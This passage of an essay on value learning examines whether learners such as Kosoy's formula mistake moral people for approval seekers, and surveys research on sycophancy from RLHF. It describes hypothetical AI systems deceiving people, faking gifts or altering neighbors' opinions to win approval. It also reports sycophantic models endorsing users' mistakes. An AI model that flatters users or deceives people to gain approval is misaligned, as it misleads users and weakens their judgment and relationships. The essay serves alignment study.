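The result also depends heavily on the 10% forecast. If approval seekers doubted the secrecy enough to share 30% of the time, the approval-only total would fall to 204 bits, and the theory's 30-bit head start would last for more than 750 secret choices. A defender of the approval theory could choose a forecast close to what people did, so a fair test has to fix the forecast in advance.

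A preference for simplicity can also make the learner miss the desire for approval. The mixed goal predicts only about 3 bits better than the moral goal, and its description must include two aims and the weight on each. If the longer description takes 20 extra bits, the learner will conclude that observers make no difference until it has seen about 600 choices of each kind.

Someone could defend the approval theory by counting imagined observers, such as an admired friend who will never hear about the gift. If imagined approval matters less than real approval, this wider goal can give the same forecasts as the mixed goal, 60% and 45%. It then also takes 196 bits, and no number of choices like these will distinguish the two goals.

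The pooled figures would look the same whether individuals had mixed goals or 45% of people always shared, 15% shared only when observed and 40% never shared. To tell these possibilities apart, the learner would have to follow the same people through many choices.

### The same choices under Kosoy's formula

Kosoy's formula scores a goal by how skillfully the person serves it, minus the length of the goal's description. It measures skill by how rarely a random policy would serve the goal as well as the person does. Because the formula doesn't score goals on how well they predict behavior, it can reverse their ranking.

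Suppose one person made all 200 choices. The moral goal is to share as often as possible, and the approval-only goal is to share when observed and keep the money otherwise. The person shared 105 times. Someone tossing a coin would share at least that often about 26% of the time, so the person's skill at the moral goal is only 1.9 bits. The person served the approval-only goal in 115 choices, the 60 observed gifts and the 55 secret refusals. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 2% of the time, which gives 5.6 bits. The approval-only goal now scores higher before the learner considers length.

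The two methods treat the 45 secret gifts differently. In the forecasting method they are surprises, which count against the approval-only goal by about 150 bits. In Kosoy's formula they are lapses by someone who is slightly better than chance at keeping money in secret, so a partly generous person can look like a clumsy approval seeker.

Both goals are crude, and the simplicity prior that Kosoy and Appel suggest would give different figures. A moral goal that let people keep a reasonable amount for themselves might also do better. Still, designers partly determine what the learner infers when they choose between these methods.

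### What happens if the system pursues approval

Suppose the learner infers that Jordan wants only approval, and a capable AI system then tries to get it for him or her. Doing good is one way to make the neighbors admire Jordan. The system could also publicize a gift that Jordan never made, or bury an embarrassing story. If a $100 donation and a forged receipt that costs $5 would win the same admiration, the system would choose the receipt because it costs less.

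Even if Jordan wanted only approval, Jordan might never have done this, because neighbors are hard to fool and getting caught is humiliating. Jordan's decent conduct depended on those limits as well as on the goal. A system that was much better at deception could pursue the same goal and behave far worse.

It could also change the audience, either by persuading the neighbors that Jordan's faults are virtues or by steering Jordan toward people who admire everyone. Kosoy's method gives the system no reason to change what Jordan wants, but Jordan's goal is about the neighbors' opinions, so changing those opinions would count as success.

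The neighbors would have some protection if they wanted to know the truth and the system also served their goals, as Kosoy intends. But if the learner concluded that everyone wanted only approval, the combined goal would give it no reason not to deceive them. The easiest way to satisfy everybody might be to make people admire one another whatever they did.

If the learner inferred a desire for status instead, it couldn't satisfy everyone, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. The system could help Jordan as much by damaging a rival's reputation as by improving Jordan's own.

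Some AI models have already learned to please people more directly, from human ratings. In a common training method, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training favors answers with a high predicted reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how raters' preference for agreement can make a model more likely to endorse users' mistakes. On about 30–40% of the prompts tested, reward models gave higher average scores to answers that endorsed a mistake than to answers that corrected it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that validated users' doubts and fueled their anger. The company began to withdraw it after three days. Futurism quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened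 the signal that kept this behavior in check. Ratings are not the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models already lean toward an answer suggested in the question before they receive any such training, whereas abandoning an answer because the user objects mostly begins in later training. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic reports that a newer version, Opus 4.7, halved the rate in relationship guidance.

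### What people would want on reflection

A goal can fit everything a person has done and still differ from what the person would want after thinking about it. One reader of Kosoy's proposal illustrated this with two definitions of happiness: a certain chemical state of the brain, and a fuller idea that wouldn't be satisfied by keeping people's brains in vats and making them feel good. The first probably takes fewer bits to describe, and ordinary human conduct serves both about equally well, so the formula would select the first.

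Approval raises the same difficulty, because nobody has ever been able to make a whole town adore them by altering its inhabitants' brains, and so nobody has had the chance to refuse. A value learner trained only on what people had done would have no evidence that most of them would immediately object to doing this.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should instead pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they hope to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Roger Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, objects that the definition is loose and that nobody can be sure the process would reach a single answer, or any answer at all.

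Even so, people's immediate preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an experiment from their 2025 preprint, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those given a franker version, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers they received 9% higher in quality.

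A learner that relied on these ratings would infer that people wanted the flattery. Many of them presumably also wanted to keep their friends, though the experiment didn't measure what they would have preferred after learning how the flattery had affected them. A model that predicts people's preferences can make a similar mistake. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred a response that could weaken the user's independence.

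Defenders of value learning can correctly reply that if Jordan wants to reflect before making important decisions, that wish is already one of Jordan's goals, and an accurate learner would in principle find it. But the record would contain little evidence of the wish if Jordan spends one evening a year wondering what really matters and makes hundreds of choices in front of other people.

Kosoy suspects that when an imperfect agent's behavior leaves its goal ambiguous, a system could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risk. Suppose the system can't tell whether Jordan wants approval or wants to help the restaurant, and it scores three plans from 0 to 10 on how well they serve each goal.

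| Plan | Score for approval | Score for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Give $100 under Jordan's name | 8 | 8 |
| Announce a gift and never make it | 10 | 0 |
| Give $120 in secret | 0 | 10 |

A system that picked a goal arbitrarily might announce the fake gift, and so might one that weighed the goals by probability. If it assigned a 99.9% probability to Jordan wanting only approval, the fake gift would have an expected score of 9.99, against 8 for the real gift under Jordan's name. A cautious system could choose the plan with the highest worst-case score, and would then make the real gift under Jordan's name without deciding which goal Jordan had.

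This answer is promising, but it requires the system to put both goals on a common scale. The system also needs a rule for ignoring far-fetched goals, such as a wish to ruin the restaurant, because no plan does well by every conceivable goal. A rule that excluded every goal with a probability below 1% would also exclude the moral goal in this example, and the system would still announce the fake gift.

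### Four remedies and what they assume

Designers could try to keep a value learner from mistaking moral people for approval seekers. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't reveal what people want, so every remedy has to add an assumption about where people's values can be observed.

The designers could give extra weight to what people do in secret. This assumes that people follow their values most closely when alone, but sometimes they do so more in company. A woman who is trying to stop drinking may refuse wine among friends and give in at home, and she would say that her friends help her do what she really wants. A learner that gave more weight to her private conduct would infer that she really wants the wine.

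Giving secret choices extra weight doesn't add evidence, either. If the learner counts five of them ten times each, the scores move as far as 50 choices would move them, even though all five may have been unusual. The learner also has to observe these choices. People who knew it was recording them would no longer be acting in secret, and recording them without their knowledge would be spying.

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Stuart Armstrong suggests a remedy based on speech. Designers would train an AI system to recognize when people lie about facts, then give it a large collection of statements about values. Armstrong reasons that people carry a model of their own values and use much the same model to interpret others, so their values feel like facts to them. Lying about values should therefore produce the same hesitations and grimaces as lying about facts. The remedy depends on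 that resemblance, which Armstrong presents as an assumption.

One commenter objected that people who claim values they lack usually believe what they are saying. Suppose 100 people say they value generosity, but 5 are lying and 15 are deceiving themselves. If we discarded every statement flagged by a detector that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of sincere speakers, about 86 statements would remain. About 17% of those would be false, compared with 20% without the detector. If Simler and Hanson are right that people hide their selfish motives from themselves, lie detection would miss most false claims about values.

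Armstrong could reply that the 15 are not mistaken. In his account, people's models of their own values define those values, so someone who sincerely believes in generosity does value it, even if they seldom give. That reply defends the remedy, but it settles the dispute between stated values and conduct by definition. Another commenter suggested asking people for comparisons, such as "I value animals more than economic growth," which commits a person to more than "I value animals" does.

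A learner could also ask people which of their motives they endorse. Jordan might admit to enjoying praise but say that the restaurant's survival should come first. The learner would then give the desire for praise less weight, even if it had strongly influenced Jordan's behavior.

This assumes that the answer isn't itself a bid for approval. Wei Dai points out that people tend to lose status when they admit to holding a moral view for the sake of status. A survey can protect people who admit this by having each participant toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 55% say yes, about 10% of the truthful answers were yes, but nobody can tell who gave them. People who are deceiving themselves will still say no when the coin lands tails, because the method protects them only from other people's disapproval, not their own.

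The last remedy treats the desire for approval as a bias, much as economists treat a tendency to overspend, and removes its effect. In the example with 200 choices, a designer using this remedy would measure what people value by how often they share in secret, which is 45% of the time. Another designer could argue that greed is the bias and that observers help people resist it, and would use the 60% rate of sharing when observed. The choices fit both corrections equally well.

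Shapira and colleagues work out a correction of this kind for AI models. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, so the corrected reward is

*r* − λ*A*.

Here *r* is the original reward, *A* is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such answers more common. Suppose a model endorses a mistake 30% of the time, and training without the penalty would multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the rate to 39%. The penalty cancels the factor of 1.5 and keeps the rate at 30%.

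The designers can apply this penalty only because they know which beliefs are false, and they also need a reliable way to detect agreement. They don't have comparable knowledge of human motives. If approval taught Jordan to be honest in childhood, the correction would have to remove Jordan's present wish for praise and leave the honesty alone, but a record of Jordan's conduct doesn't show which of the two motivated each action.

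### Three views of what human values are

Whether a value learner is wrong to infer a desire for approval depends partly on what "human values" means. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, distinguishes a broad moral ideal from people's actual preferences. He expects AI systems to serve those preferences, most of which concern people's own lives, families and friends, because people will buy systems that work for them rather than for humanity.

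As evidence, Barnett cites 2019 spending figures in which the median American household spent about 3% of its money on gifts and charity. Many people also eat meat while privately admitting that they dislike the suffering it causes. In this view, a learner that found little moral concern in people's conduct might be right, which would disappoint anyone who hoped it would pursue moral ideals. But the spending figure leaves out unpaid help and the many things people refuse to do for money because they think them wrong.

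Wei Dai doubted that people would keep spending most of their resources on selfish wants. If they became vastly richer, they might satisfy those wants fairly easily and then spend mostly on moral aims, for which more money is always useful. Barnett replied that people today are much richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income.

Wei Dai worries more about bad moral reasoning than about selfishness, and regards much of morality as a competition for status, including on LessWrong. Members there gain status by catching one another's careless arguments, and Wei Dai thinks this competition has improved their moral thinking. But the desire for status can also lead people to terrible views, and nobody yet has a convincing method for telling the good views from the terrible ones. Wei Dai would therefore keep humanity's options open until people understand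 values better, which counts against letting a system fix its goals by what people admire today. Wei Dai also warns against simply trying to make people care less about status, because much of ordinary morality depends on that concern.

Dearnaley defines human values biologically, as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave people. Some are private wants, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, including the sense that most of that money belongs to someone else. Together they rank some outcomes clearly and leave others open, so many different utility functions are compatible with them. In Dearnaley's view, people don't have one short goal for a value learner to find.

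A commenter objected that evolved preferences also include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, and that they conflict with one another. Dearnaley answered that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. This restriction leaves out disputed values but still includes the desire for approval, which nearly everyone shares.

Dearnaley offers a way to handle desires that have become harmful. People evolved to like sugar when it was scarce, and many now eat enough to make themselves ill. In such cases, Dearnaley would have AI systems discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer, which brings back part of Yudkowsky's proposal. The desire for approval could become harmful in the same way. Approval was useful when it came from neighbors who knew a person and could withdraw it, but an AI system that praises everything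 a person does can supply it without limit.
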